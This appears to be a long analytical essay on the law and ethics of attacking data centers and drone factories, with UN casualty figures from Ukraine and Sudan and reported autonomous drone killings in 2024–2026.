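People call a facility with both military and civilian users a dual-use object. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026) calls the term misleading, because the law has no category between military and civilian. A data center that hosts one army program and a thousand shops is legally a military objective. The attacker must consider the shops at the next stage, when judging *in bello* proportionality and taking feasible precautions. There are two rival views about this stage.

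The United States and Israel hold that a data center used by both an army and civilians is a military object as a whole. If the attacker cannot hit one part of the building without damaging the rest, damage to the civilian servers inside does not count as civilian harm. The ICRC's view, which is also widely accepted, is that an attacker must weigh damage to the civilian parts. The attacker must also choose a narrower method if one would work, such as cutting off the army's access to its data by hacking instead of bombing the building.

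Both views count deaths and injuries among the people inside, damage to neighbouring buildings, and foreseeable physical harm further away, such as the death of a patient whose hospital has lost its records. Neither counts mere inconvenience. Lawyers also disagree about whether the failure of a service counts when nobody suffers physical harm, and about whether data is itself an "object". If it is, wiping out a town's land records would count as destroying an object.

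### The Amazon strikes of March 2026

Before sunrise on 1 March 2026, the day after the war began, Iranian Shahed drones struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to companies and governments. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* reports that debris from a nearby strike damaged a third AWS data center, in Bahrain, the same morning. For the first 24 hours, Amazon said only that "objects" had caused sparks and fire, according to EnterpriseAM, a news service whose own website went down. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that Amazon then confirmed drones had "directly struck" the Emirati sites. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut the power, and the water used to put out the fires caused further damage.

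AWS groups its buildings into availability zones, spaced far enough apart that one fire or flood should not disable two of them. The Emirates had three zones, and the strikes crippled two. A customer who kept copies in two zones picked at random had a one in three chance that both were damaged.

Abuwasel lists outages at three large banks (Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank), the payment companies Hubpay and Alaan, the data company Snowflake, and Careem, which runs taxis and deliveries. EnterpriseAM also lists the food-delivery service Talabat and the trading app Sarwa. Several recovered by moving to Amazon data centers in Europe, Asia or the United States, but AWS services in the Emirates were still faulty on 11 March.

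In September Amazon told customers that it could not restore data they had kept only in one of the Emirati zones or only in Bahrain. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that most customers had by then recovered from backups or copies. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain affected several zones, which was more than Amazon had designed its services to withstand. A company can avoid such losses by keeping a copy abroad, but many governments require certain data to stay inside the country, and Abuwasel points out that an emergency transfer could break those laws.

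Iranian state television said the attacks aimed to identify the data centers' role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. Taken literally, this is an admission that the strikes were unlawful, since an attacker must establish a building's role before bombing it. State media also gave a better reason, saying that the American military was using AI systems on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude, for intelligence analysis and war simulations.

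That may well have been true of AWS as a whole, but there was no public evidence that any army was using these buildings. American rules normally require cloud companies to keep military data inside the United States or on American bases unless an official authorises something else. Just Security thinks any military use of the Gulf centers more likely involved running AI than storing data, because sending data over long distances causes delays. Other armies in the region might also have been customers. *Data centres are the new target in modern warfare during Iran war* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute thought it very likely that the facilities were purely civilian. Moffet and Travers call the strikes likely war crimes, while Just Security declines to judge without more facts.

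The presumption of civilian status supports Moffet and Travers here. Iran needed information about the buildings, but publicly it offered only information about their owner. If its commanders knew more, the legal position could be different, but outsiders would have no way to tell.

### Later attacks on both sides

According to Lawfare, American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on 5 March. SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Lebanon, cites reports that one of them had links to the Revolutionary Guards. If so, the case that it was a military objective is stronger than for the Amazon sites, although the links could range from running missile software there to paying for its electricity.

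A strike on 11 March hit Bank Sepah, a state-run bank in Tehran that pays most of Iran's soldiers and Revolutionary Guards. The Jerusalem Post describes the target as the bank's data center and cites a report that it was processing military salaries at the time. The Reuters account in ARY News' *Iran threatens to target banks linked to US, Israel* (2026) mentions only an administrative building. Iran blamed the United States and Israel.

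A payroll computer's contribution to military action is harder to establish than a targeting computer's. Unpaid soldiers may eventually fight less well, but so may soldiers who get no letters from home. The United States holds that an army may attack objects that sustain the enemy's war effort economically, a view most other states reject. A study group of the International Law Association, which Just Security cites, requires a close connection between the object and the fighting. By that standard, the bank was probably not a lawful target. Iran responded the same day by threatening banks and economic interests linked to the United States or Israel, and its Tasnim news agency published a list of around 30 technology sites in the region.

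On 1 April, Iranian missiles hit the telecom company Batelco's headquarters in Hamala, Bahrain, which housed AWS equipment, according to Al Bawaba's *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle’s Dubai data center* (2026). The next day the Revolutionary Guards claimed to have struck an Oracle data center in Dubai, but Dubai's government said the report was false.

On 6 April an American-Israeli air strike destroyed the computing center of Sharif University of Technology, Iran's leading engineering school. Its president, Massoud Tajrishy, wrote in an open letter (Sharif University of Technology, 2026) that the strike had wiped out servers and research data gathered over decades. The center supported Iran's AI platform and other digital services, according to The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026). Reports suggested that the target was computing for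 defence research, but Business Today's *Why Iran’s Elite Sharif University of Technology got bombed* (2026) notes that Israel had released no detailed evidence about the university's facilities. Defence research would make a computing center a military objective if it fed into current or planned operations. Without that evidence, the public can judge this strike no better than it can judge Iran's strikes in the Emirates.

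After the ceasefire collapsed in July, Iran attacked Amazon's site in Bahrain again. Iran said on Telegram that Amazon provided cloud services to American military intelligence, according to Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a reprinted CNN report. On 24 July the Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed what remained of an Amazon center, without giving its location, the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily reported. The New York Sun's *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted as Satellite Images Back Up Latest Claims* (2026) reports satellite images consistent with a strike.

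By August, CNN had counted at least five data centers that Iran or the United States had attacked. The separate reports add up to nine data centers if all are accurate, or eight if the Batelco site is the same Bahrain facility that debris damaged in March.

### A center with one tenth military use

An invented case illustrates how much the two legal views differ. A data center has 1,000 servers. An army rents 100 of them to process pictures from its drones, and the other 900 serve a hospital, a bank and a film-streaming company. The army keeps working copies of everything in two similar centers elsewhere and can switch to them in 20 minutes. Ten technicians are in the building at night.

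The center passes the first part of the test, since it is enough that a tenth of its servers help to direct drones. On the second part, Just Security argues that destroying one center still gives a definite advantage, though a smaller one, when the army has copies. That seems generous to the attacker here, because a 20-minute delay hardly justifies a missile except during an assault.

| Expected effect of the strike | Civilian harm on the American and Israeli view? | Civilian harm on the ICRC's view? |
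|---|---|---|
| The 900 civilian servers burn | No | Yes |
| Some of the technicians die | Yes | Yes |
| Fire spreads to the warehouse next door | Yes | Yes |
| A hospital patient dies because the records are gone, and the attacker could have foreseen it | Yes | Yes |
| The bank's customers cannot pay for three days | No | No |
| The streaming company loses its only copy of its accounts | No | Disputed |

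The views differ mainly on whether to count the damage to the servers. If each server cost $20,000, the ICRC would have the attacker weigh $18 million of civilian equipment against 20 minutes of confusion, and the strike would almost certainly be excessive. On the American and Israeli view, the attacker would not have to weigh the equipment at all. An attacker who expected to kill two technicians would still have a hard time justifying the strike for so small a gain, but if the attacker telephoned a warning and the technicians left in time, there would be very little to weigh against it. So the choice between these views matters most when an attack destroys a great deal and kills nobody, the kind of attack that defenders of machine warfare hope for.

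Backups complicate this calculation. The army's copies make a strike on any single center less useful, and so harder to justify, but they also mean that an enemy who wants a lasting effect has to destroy all three centers, along with 2,700 civilian servers. Several NATO states have declared that they assess the advantage of an attack as a whole, and three strikes that together blind an army's drones would bring a large military advantage. An army that spreads its programs over many commercial centers therefore protects each one a little but exposes all of them to a larger campaign. Civilian backups lower the expected harm of an attack, so a hospital that copies its records abroad makes a strike on its data center slightly easier to justify.

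Moffet and Travers would condemn the strike without this weighing. They argue that bombing a mixed center risks being indiscriminate because a bomb cannot hit only 100 of 1,000 servers. They cite the Tallinn Manual, an expert study of how the law applies to cyber operations, which reaches a similar conclusion about a cyberattack that cripples a mostly civilian center when a narrower one would do. But the prevailing view treats the whole building as one military objective, so a bomb aimed at it has a specific target. Their argument is stronger when it rests on precautions. If hackers could cut the army off from its 100 servers, then under the ICRC's view the attacker could not burn the other 900.

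### Should data centers ever be lawful targets?

SMEX argues that the law of war should not allow attacks on data centers. Its director, Mohamad Najem, compares them with the electric grid and sewage systems, because schools, hospitals and payments increasingly depend on them. Moffet and Travers hold that the law already prohibits such attacks in general, but they accept that military use can turn a center into a military objective. Just Security's article does not share this presumption. It argues that if American or other forces relied on the Gulf centers for operations in the region, the second part of the test was clearly satisfied, and that a center running military AI evidently qualifies as a military objective. Andrew Reddie, a professor of public policy at Berkeley, told CNN that one center could both hold military data and serve the market, and that Amazon looks thoroughly American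 to Iran.

The disagreement is largely about what should happen when an army starts using a data center. Under an unconditional ban on attacks, a government could run its drones from the same servers as a children's hospital, and the enemy would not be allowed to attack them. This would give armies a strong incentive to share servers with civilians. Even hospitals lose their protection, normally after a warning, if somebody uses them to commit acts harmful to the enemy. A similar agreement could protect data centers that keep military customers out.

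Such an agreement would be difficult to enforce. An observer can see a gun on a hospital roof, but nobody can tell from outside which programs a server is running, and companies guard that information. James Shires, co-director of the British think tank Virtual Routes, told Euronews that an agreement was unlikely anyway, since states willing to attack critical infrastructure would have little reason to respect one. SMEX focuses much of its effort on a more practical demand, a firewall between military and civilian use.

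States must already take feasible precautions to protect civilians under their control from the effects of attacks, and Just Security describes three ways to do this for data centers. A state can keep its army out of commercial centers altogether, put military servers in a separate building, or at least avoid sharing a center with health services and banks. South Korea built a separate center for its defence documents, and when North Korea attacked it in 2017, civilian services were unaffected. Amazon sells the Pentagon self-contained modules that can operate away from the company's ordinary sites.

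Israel's answer is that commercial clouds offer capabilities that a state's own centers can't match. Moffet and Travers compare this with building a munitions factory in a residential area, which no state may do merely because the site is convenient. The comparison is a good one, but "feasible" leaves room for argument, and *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), leaves open whether the duty requires strict physical separation. *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) recommends spreading data centers over a wider area, but that protects civilian services only if the army's programs are not spread across the same centers.

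### Engineers, cloud staff and weapons workers

Bombing a data center or a factory can kill the people who work there. They are legally civilians, who lose protection only while taking a direct part in the fighting. Flying a drone counts as direct participation, but building one does not. An army may therefore bomb a drone factory but may not aim at its workers, and it must include their expected deaths in the proportionality assessment. Some lawyers would give those deaths less weight, because people who work in an arms plant know that it may be attacked. At home, the workers have the same protection as other civilians.

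Moral philosophers disagree about whether the law has this right. Walzer comes close to the legal position. He separates people who make what soldiers need to fight, such as shells, from those who make what soldiers need to live, such as bread. In his view, an army may attack munitions workers in their factories, though not in their homes, and may not attack farmers at all. Cécile Fabre challenges this distinction in *Guns, Food, and Liability to Attack in War* (2009). Soldiers need both food and rifles to fight, so it is hard to see why supplying only one of them would make a person liable to attack. Fabre thinks what matters is how much a person contributes to wrongful killing, and that most individual workers contribute too little to be liable to be killed.

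McMahan asks who is responsible for an unjust threat, and he accepts that civilians can be. His best-known example is the executives of the United Fruit Company, who pressed the American government to overthrow Guatemala's president in 1954. They carried no weapons but were more responsible for that attack than the people who fought in it. McMahan thinks such cases are rare. Most civilians are only slightly responsible, and killing them would do little to stop the war, so they are liable to lesser harms at most, such as the hardship that sanctions cause.

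Drones challenge Fabre's point about small contributions. If the plant making 100 drones a day has 2,000 workers, and one drone in 50 kills somebody, its drones kill 730 people a year, or more than one for every three workers. Many soldiers never kill anyone, so an assembly worker at such a plant may contribute more to the killing, on average, than a soldier whom everyone agrees the enemy may shoot. The average is misleading in one respect, because a worker who resigned would save nobody if the manager hired a replacement the next day.

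The Russian factories that Ukraine has struck employ a varied workforce. On 1 July 2025 Ukrainian drones hit the Kupol plant in Izhevsk, more than 1,000 kilometres from Ukraine, killing three people and injuring dozens. Kupol makes air-defence systems and, according to Ukraine, attack drones. Russia's largest drone plant, in the Alabuga industrial zone near Yelabuga in Tatarstan, assembles the Russian version of the Shahed. The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that the plant had recruited about 200 young women, mostly from African countries, through advertisements promising work and study in fields such as catering. Some learned only after they arrived that they would be building drones. Teenagers from a nearby technical college also worked there.

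These recruits contributed as much to each drone as the Russian workers did, but were far less responsible for what it did. On McMahan's account, an engineer who improves the drone's guidance, knowing where Russia will send it, is a much better candidate for liability than either the recruits or the Russian workers. But all three may be in the building when Ukraine bombs it, so Ukraine faces Lazar's dilemma about how much responsibility makes a person liable.

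Ukraine does not need to settle whether the workers are liable to justify bombing the plant. If a strike closed the hypothetical factory for a month, there would be 3,000 fewer drones and 60 fewer deaths. Killing three workers would be proportionate even if all of them were entirely innocent, provided Ukraine was aiming at the machinery and had no less harmful way to stop production. Liability matters when the attacker aims at the workers themselves. In April 2024 a Ukrainian drone hit a dormitory in Alabuga and injured at least a dozen people. Ukrainian sources said that the target was drone production. If the dormitory had been the real target, the attack would have been unlawful, and also hard to defend on McMahan's account, given who lived there.

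The same reasoning does not permit Russia to kill workers in Ukrainian drone factories. McMahan would say that those workers are helping to resist an invasion and have done nothing to make themselves liable to attack, and that Russia's benefit from facing fewer Ukrainian drones cannot justify killing them. The law of war treats the factories and workers on both sides alike.

Cloud staff are further from the killing than factory workers. A technician who replaces a failed disk in the hypothetical data center usually doesn't know whether it held drone pictures or movies. Fabre's and McMahan's standards both protect that technician. They give less protection to an engineer who works full time on an army's targeting software and knows what it is for. Other civilians join wars much more directly. ICRC's *From hackers to tech companies* (2025) describes hackers who often attack banks, hospitals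 and energy networks. A hacker who shuts down an intensive care ward from home has a weaker claim to immunity than a technician whose employer has an army as a customer.

Whether or not the workers are liable to be killed, an attacker who can choose the hour should usually strike when the building is nearly empty. Killing them is unnecessary if an attack at another hour would destroy the same machines.

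### Counting the services at risk before a war

A state at war has a duty to separate its military computers from civilian ones, and states should prepare for this in peacetime. A government deciding whether to fight has another reason to examine its servers, cables and power lines, because *ad bellum* proportionality covers the harm it can foresee its enemy doing in response. It should know which hospitals, banks and water companies share a building or substation with its drones.

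Suppose a government's army rents space in three commercial data centers that also serve hospitals and banks, and the enemy has a 20 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. If the army moved into a single center of its own, the enemy would have less reason to bomb the other three. The new center might cost a billion dollars and take two years to build, and that expense belongs in the same calculation as the price of the army's drones. If the government decides that separation costs too much, it has chosen to put the hospitals and banks at risk, and it must include them in its estimate of the war's harm even though the enemy would drop the bombs.

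The services at risk may also be in another country. The customers who lost access to their banks in March 2026 lived mostly in the Emirates, whose government had not started the war. Some of the exposure came from Gulf governments' rules about keeping data at home. But the United States and Israel chose when to attack, and the danger was already known. Moffet and Travers note that just before the war the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had warned that the Gulf's investment in computing had made the region vulnerable.

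## Who is killed and injured in wars fought with drones and robots

Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers mostly deprived civilians of services and data. In Ukraine and Sudan, drones kill and injure civilians directly, and on a much larger scale. The best counts, from the United Nations, cover wars in which people use unmanned weapons alongside artillery, bombs and missiles, so they can help test whether unmanned weapons shift harm onto civilians. Nobody has a comparable count for a war between machines.

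### How the UN counts casualties in Ukraine

The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine counts civilian casualties, meaning people killed or injured. Its investigators add a case only when they have reasonable grounds to believe that the war caused the harm and that the victim was a civilian, so every total is a minimum. Totals also rise as investigators finish old cases. The mission's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — May 2026* (2026) reported 274 killed and 1,763 injured that month, and its June update raised those figures to 282 and 1,794.

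By mid-November 2026 the mission had counted almost 18,000 civilians killed and almost 58,000 injured since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, according to Global Issues' *Ukraine* (2026), a UN News report. The count is uneven because the monitors cannot work freely in Russia or in the parts of Ukraine that Russia occupies. Russian attacks on territory controlled by Ukraine's government caused about 97 percent of the casualties the monitors verified in 2025. Russian authorities reported that Ukrainian attacks killed 253 civilians in Russia that year, a figure the mission could not check. In October 2026 Russian officials' statements on individual incidents added up to at least 59 people killed in Russia and 90 in occupied territory.

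The mission counts people killed or injured by the fighting. Its totals do not normally include patients who die because an ambulance crew is too afraid to come or because the heating has failed.

### Casualties by type of weapon

The monitors distinguish short-range drones from long-range weapons. Most short-range drones are FPV drones, which armies use near the front. Long-range weapons are missiles and attack drones such as the Shahed, which can hit cities hundreds of kilometres away. The mission's summaries do not separate long-range drones from missiles, so they do not show how many civilians long-range drones alone have killed.

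*2025 deadliest year for civilians in Ukraine since 2022* (2026), the mission's annual summary, gives the figures for the first two rows and the last row of this table. The remaining row is calculated by subtraction.

| Weapon | Civilians killed and injured in 2024 | Civilians killed and injured in 2025 | Change in casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range drones | 226 killed, 1,528 injured | 577 killed, 3,288 injured | +120% |
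| Long-range missiles and drones | 531 killed, 2,569 injured | 682 killed, 4,443 injured | +65% |
| Everything else, including artillery, bombs and mines | 1,331 killed, 5,041 injured | 1,255 killed, 4,411 injured | −11% |
| All weapons | 2,088 killed, 9,138 injured | 2,514 killed, 12,142 injured | +31% |

The toll rose faster in 2026. From January to October the mission verified 2,957 civilians killed and 17,218 injured, 63 percent more casualties than in the same months of 2025, according to *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — October 2026* (2026). Short-range drones killed 418 civilians and injured 2,437 in the first half of the year, up from 218 and 1,511 a year earlier, according to Reuters' *UN reports jump in Ukraine civilian toll driven by drone attacks* (2026). The 418 deaths exceed the 395 that the mission attributed to these drones in the first three years and two months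 of the war.

The mix of weapons then changed. The next table shows how many people were killed or injured in three months for which the mission published a detailed breakdown. The figures come from its December 2025 update, an August 2026 report on Global Issues and the October update.

| Weapon | December 2025 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles and drones | 342 (33%) | 1,150 (38%) | 1,285 (55%) |
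| Short-range drones | 314 (30%) | 821 (27%) | 448 (19%) |
| Air-dropped bombs | 171 (16%) | 858 (28%) | 423 (18%) |
| Artillery, mines and everything else | 218 (21%) | 218 (7%) | 197 (8%) |
| All weapons | 1,045 | 3,047 | 2,353 |

July 2026 was the worst month for civilians since March 2022, and air-dropped bombs, not drones, were the main reason it was worse than June. Bombs caused 353 casualties in June and 858 in July, which accounts for about two thirds of the increase. Most of these are glide bombs, which have folding wings and let crewed jets attack from well behind their own lines. In one of the deadliest single attacks of the war, on 2 November, several bombs hit a school in Komyshuvakha, in south-eastern Ukraine, where people had gathered in and around an underground shelter to receive aid. Ukrainian authorities had counted 72 dead and four missing by 16 November, according to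 the mission's *In Ukraine Civilians Die at Alarming Rates Amid Intensifying Attacks* (2026). The mission had by then confirmed that dozens of the dead were civilians.

Casualties from short-range drones fell from 821 in July to 562 in September, according to EconoTimes' *UN Says Ukraine Civilian Casualties Rose 85% in September* (2026), and to 448 in October. Autumn weather may have grounded some drones, and some residents may have left. A local ceasefire near Kherson probably helped too.

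### Attacks on civilians in Kherson

Kherson is a city in southern Ukraine on the Dnipro river. Russian forces occupied it in 2022, left that November, and now hold the opposite bank a few kilometres away. Two areas near the river, Antonivka and Dniprovskyi, lie within easy reach of their drones.

Human Rights Watch documented at least 45 Russian drone strikes in these two areas that appeared to target civilians deliberately. Its researchers interviewed survivors and witnesses and studied videos that Russian military channels posted on Telegram. *Listen, Run, Hide*, its illustrated account of the investigation, describes a couple named Petro and Tetiana, who owned a grocery shop in Antonivka. Each morning at seven, Petro drove Tetiana to a roundabout at the edge of the suburb, and she walked the last kilometre because drone operators targeted cars beyond that point.

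An FPV pilot watches the target through the drone's camera until just before impact, so a hit on a cyclist can be good evidence of intent and is harder to excuse as a stray shot than a shell that lands in a street. But Ukrainian soldiers hold positions all over Kherson, including in Antonivka, and pilots may have mistaken some civilian cars for military ones. The 45 strikes are those that researchers could document well, so they do not show what share of all drone casualties came from deliberate attacks on civilians.

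The UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine concluded in May 2025 that Russian drone attacks on civilians in Kherson province amounted to murder as a crime against humanity. The UN's monitoring mission found similar conduct elsewhere near the front. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's short-range drone strikes cause over 3,000 civilian casualties in Ukraine* summarises a bulletin that describes operators deliberately attacking people who were driving private cars, cycling or walking outdoors.

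In October 2026 the two armies observed a temporary ceasefire around Oleshky, across the river from the city. Both presumably still had drones but had stopped launching them. During the ceasefire, the mission recorded no civilian casualties from attacks in Kherson region, though mines continued to kill or injure people. It counted six people killed and 105 injured in the region over the whole month, fewer than in earlier months.

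### What drones do to soldiers

Neither Russia nor Ukraine publishes full casualty figures, as The Star's *Civilian casualties in Ukraine up sharply in 2025, UN monitor says* (2026) notes, so estimates of what kills soldiers are rough. In early 2025 Roman Kostenko, a senior member of the defence committee in Ukraine's parliament, estimated that drones cause about 70 percent of casualties on both sides, and commanders gave higher figures for some battles. These are impressions from one side's officials, plausible given how many drones both armies fly, but outsiders cannot check them.

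Short-range drones caused about 26 percent of civilian casualties in 2025, or about 320 a month by the UN mission's figures. The total for soldiers is much larger. If only 10,000 soldiers were killed or injured each month on the two sides together, which is almost certainly too low, and drones caused 70 percent of these casualties, they hit 7,000 soldiers a month. Even on this cautious assumption, short-range drones hit more than 20 soldiers for each civilian casualty the UN could verify.

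The use of machines in the war in Ukraine has moved many soldiers out of vehicles and off open roads, but the war has still killed a great many of them.

### Sudan

Sudan's army has been fighting a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, since April 2023, and both use drones. On 15 June 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that his office had documented more than 1,000 civilians killed by drone strikes in Sudan from January to May. Long-range drones had also destroyed aid convoys and energy infrastructure, according to the AFP report in Space War's *Robot weapons must not become 'licence for atrocity crimes'*.

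That is about 200 deaths a month. Short-range drones in Ukraine killed about 70 civilians a month in the first half of 2026, although armies there fly vastly more drones. The comparison is loose because it leaves out deaths from long-range drones in Ukraine, and because investigators have much worse access in Sudan, where the count probably misses more deaths. Still, it suggests that the number of civilians killed depends less on how many drones are used than on where they go and whether anything can stop them.

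The figure covers only drone attacks, so it can't show whether civilians now make up a larger share of Sudan's dead than before. Showing that would also require counts of deaths from guns, shells and hunger, and of fighters' deaths.

*Speed, Scale and Disregard* (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026), a report by the Norwegian Refugee Council, an aid organisation, compared conflicts in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Gaza, Iran, Lebanon, Sudan and Ukraine. It found that drones had become the largest cause of civilian deaths in several of them. More than 100 states and dozens of armed groups now own drones. But the report also lists causes that long predate drones and do not depend on who pilots a weapon, including sieges, heavy explosives in towns, second strikes that kill rescuers, and a wish to make civilians suffer.

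### The ten drones near Bakhmut

Nearly all the drones in these counts had a pilot or flew to coordinates that a person had set. Reports of killings by autonomous weapons concern two incidents in Ukraine, and the evidence for one is much stronger.

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, described a 2024 test to New Scientist at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) relays his account that Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in a setting called Terminator mode. The drones had no connection to an operator, sent back no video, and were to search an area and attack what they found there. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said.

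The drones sent nothing back, so nobody watched the attacks. Crews later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". This is weak evidence of who killed whom, because soldiers had been fighting over that ground for a long time, and an overhead camera can show a body but not always which weapon killed the person, or on which day.

The account also rests on Kokhanovskyy alone, who makes and supplies drones and has a commercial interest in their reputation. Kyiv has not confirmed it and probably will not, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), because Ukraine officially fields no system that selects and attacks targets without human involvement. But Kokhanovskyy was speaking at an embassy event about something his own government prohibits, which makes it less likely that he invented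 the story. The test probably took place, and it likely killed two people, but the evidence for the deaths is weak.

If it happened as described, the setting was close to unlawful by design, because a drone that attacks everything it finds will attack wounded or surrendering soldiers and civilians who have stayed behind, as well as soldiers who are fighting.

### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a small Russian drone that looks like a model aeroplane, flew toward a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. It hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old university student, and two men aged 41 and 48. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes the investigation.

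Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to that gas station. Near it, the drone was to pick its own final target, most likely a propane tank, from what it had learned to recognise. Ukrainian investigators gave several reasons for thinking so:

- The drones that struck the city had cameras but no antennas through which an operator could steer them.
- The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, and none of them transmitted radio signals.
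- Investigators found small Nvidia computers, of a model called Jetson Orin, inside.
- The computer's contents were not encrypted. Experts could see terrain pictures for navigation, and code that showed which kinds of object the drone was to attack.

The missing antennas prove little by themselves, since some Russian drones trail a fibre-optic cable and others fly to fixed coordinates. The computer and its code distinguish this drone from those. The reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Readers depend on Ukrainian officials and experts for information about that drone and about what the code contained. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies thinks this would be the first documented case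 of a Russian drone of this kind killing civilians.

The lawyer León Castellanos-Jankiewicz sees the case as a gap in the law. International criminal law usually requires intent, and *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) asks who intended the three deaths when the operators had selected a category of target but no victim. But the operators chose this gas station, in an inhabited city, and attacking it was unlawful unless an army was using it, so their responsibility seems fairly clear. Responsibility would be much harder to assign if drones of the kind Kokhanovskyy described killed a farmer while searching a field for soldiers.

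The drone in Zaporizhzhia was aimed at an object, as Canning and the ICRC would both prefer, but it missed and killed three people. A drone flying to fixed coordinates might have hit the same wall, while a pilot might have steered around it or chosen to chase the student. One crash isn't enough to determine whether autonomy makes such deaths more or less common. Some experts told the Times that future weapons should be required to carry AI, because shells and unguided bombs can't detect what they are about to hit.

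Türk reacted to the reports of autonomous killings on 7 September by calling for an urgent ban on weapons that can kill without human involvement, AFP's Japanese service reported. Ukraine is testing such drones over Crimea, but nobody has reported deaths from them there so far.

### Whether the harm has moved from soldiers to civilians

Critics of remote warfare expect it to move danger from soldiers to civilians. The UN counts don't directly measure the effects of combat between machines, because they list casualties by the weapon that caused them, and those weapons were mostly aimed at people or at places where people live. When an interceptor destroys a Shahed drone over a field, or aerial drones stop a column of ground robots, there is usually no casualty to record. The counts therefore show what happens when armies with many machines continue to attack people.

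The most direct measure would be the civilian share of all deaths. If 300,000 soldiers had died in Ukraine, the 18,000 civilian deaths the UN has verified would be a little under 6 percent of the total. The true share is higher, because the UN count misses many deaths, especially in Mariupol in 2022. Nobody can say whether the share is rising. Verified civilian deaths were 39 percent higher in January to October 2026 than in the same months of 2025, so the share rose unless soldiers' deaths increased by at least as much.

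Short clashes can be quite different. According to official tolls, more than three quarters of the people killed in the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 were civilians, though shelling in Kashmir explains that share better than drones do.

The war in Ukraine killed about 8,500 civilians in 2022, before most short-range attack drones came into use, and that was more than three times as many as in 2025. The 2022 figure is the mission's total at the end of July 2026 minus its annual figures for later years. Civilians died in 2022 because Russia besieged Mariupol and assaulted other cities before the front line stabilized. The toll fell to 1,974 in 2023, then rose each year as the number of drones grew. An army advancing through cities with guns and tanks killed civilians faster than the drone war has so far, though the gap has narrowed in 2026.

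Civilian harm has spread to cities far from the front, but places near the front still suffer heavily. In 2025 about 63 percent of civilian casualties occurred in frontline areas. Long-range weapons caused 28 percent of casualties in 2024, 35 percent in 2025 and 55 percent in October 2026, and in May and June most of their victims were in cities far from the fighting, such as Kyiv and Dnipro. But of the five places with the most casualties in October, only Kyiv, with 199, is far from the front. The other four, Kramatorsk, Sloviansk, Kharkiv and Zaporizhzhia, had 558 in total.

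Near the front, casualty counts can also fall while danger rises, because people leave. Danielle Bell, who heads the monitoring mission, said that short-range drones had made many frontline areas "effectively uninhabitable" and that many people who had endured years of war left in 2025. Suppose 1,000 people live in a village and ten are killed or injured each month, a risk of 1 percent. If 800 leave and drones then kill or injure four people a month, the count falls by more than half, but the risk for each person who stays doubles to 2 percent.

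Those who stay are disproportionately old. People aged 60 and over are a quarter of Ukraine's population, but they made up more than 45 percent of the civilians killed in frontline areas in 2025. Leaving is also dangerous. On 25 December a short-range drone struck a car carrying volunteers who were evacuating residents from Kostiantynivka, killing one aid worker and injuring two others. Earlier that month another short-range drone killed a woman and injured her two adult children in Russian-occupied Horlivka.

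### Would artillery have killed more?

Defenders of drones can reply that drones should be compared with the shells armies would otherwise have fired. A drone carries a small charge and a camera, and its pilot can turn it away from a house with children in the yard. An artillery crew firing at a village may need dozens of shells to destroy what one drone could hit.

Between 2024 and 2025, casualties from short-range drones rose by 2,111, while casualties from artillery, bombs, mines and all other causes fell by 706, about a third as much. Drones therefore do not appear to have simply replaced shells. Artillery and rocket fire still killed 43 civilians and injured 165 in December 2025, when the mission counted them separately, though short-range drones killed and injured more.

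This shows that drones were largely used in addition to older weapons. It doesn't show what would have happened without drones, because Russia also tried harder to take ground in 2025 and would have needed other weapons to do so. Artillery remained in use after drones took over many of its targets, though it may have hit fewer villages, or the same villages less often.

Drones can be less dangerous to civilians than artillery in each attack and still kill more of them overall. Suppose, using invented figures, that destroying a mortar in a village takes 60 shells, each with a 2 percent chance of killing a resident. That makes 1.2 expected deaths. If three drones, each with a 5 percent chance, could do the same job, the expected deaths would fall to 0.15, an eighth as many. But if the army then attacked ten targets with drones for every one it used to shell, the expected deaths would rise to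 1.5. Cheap drones make such an increase easy, because pilots can use them to chase a single car that no gun crew would fire 60 shells at.

Whether drones make strikes more careful also depends on the pilot wanting to be careful. In Kherson, the camera let Russian pilots hunt particular civilians. A drone could follow Petro's van, which artillery across the river could not have done.

### Attacks on cities and energy supplies

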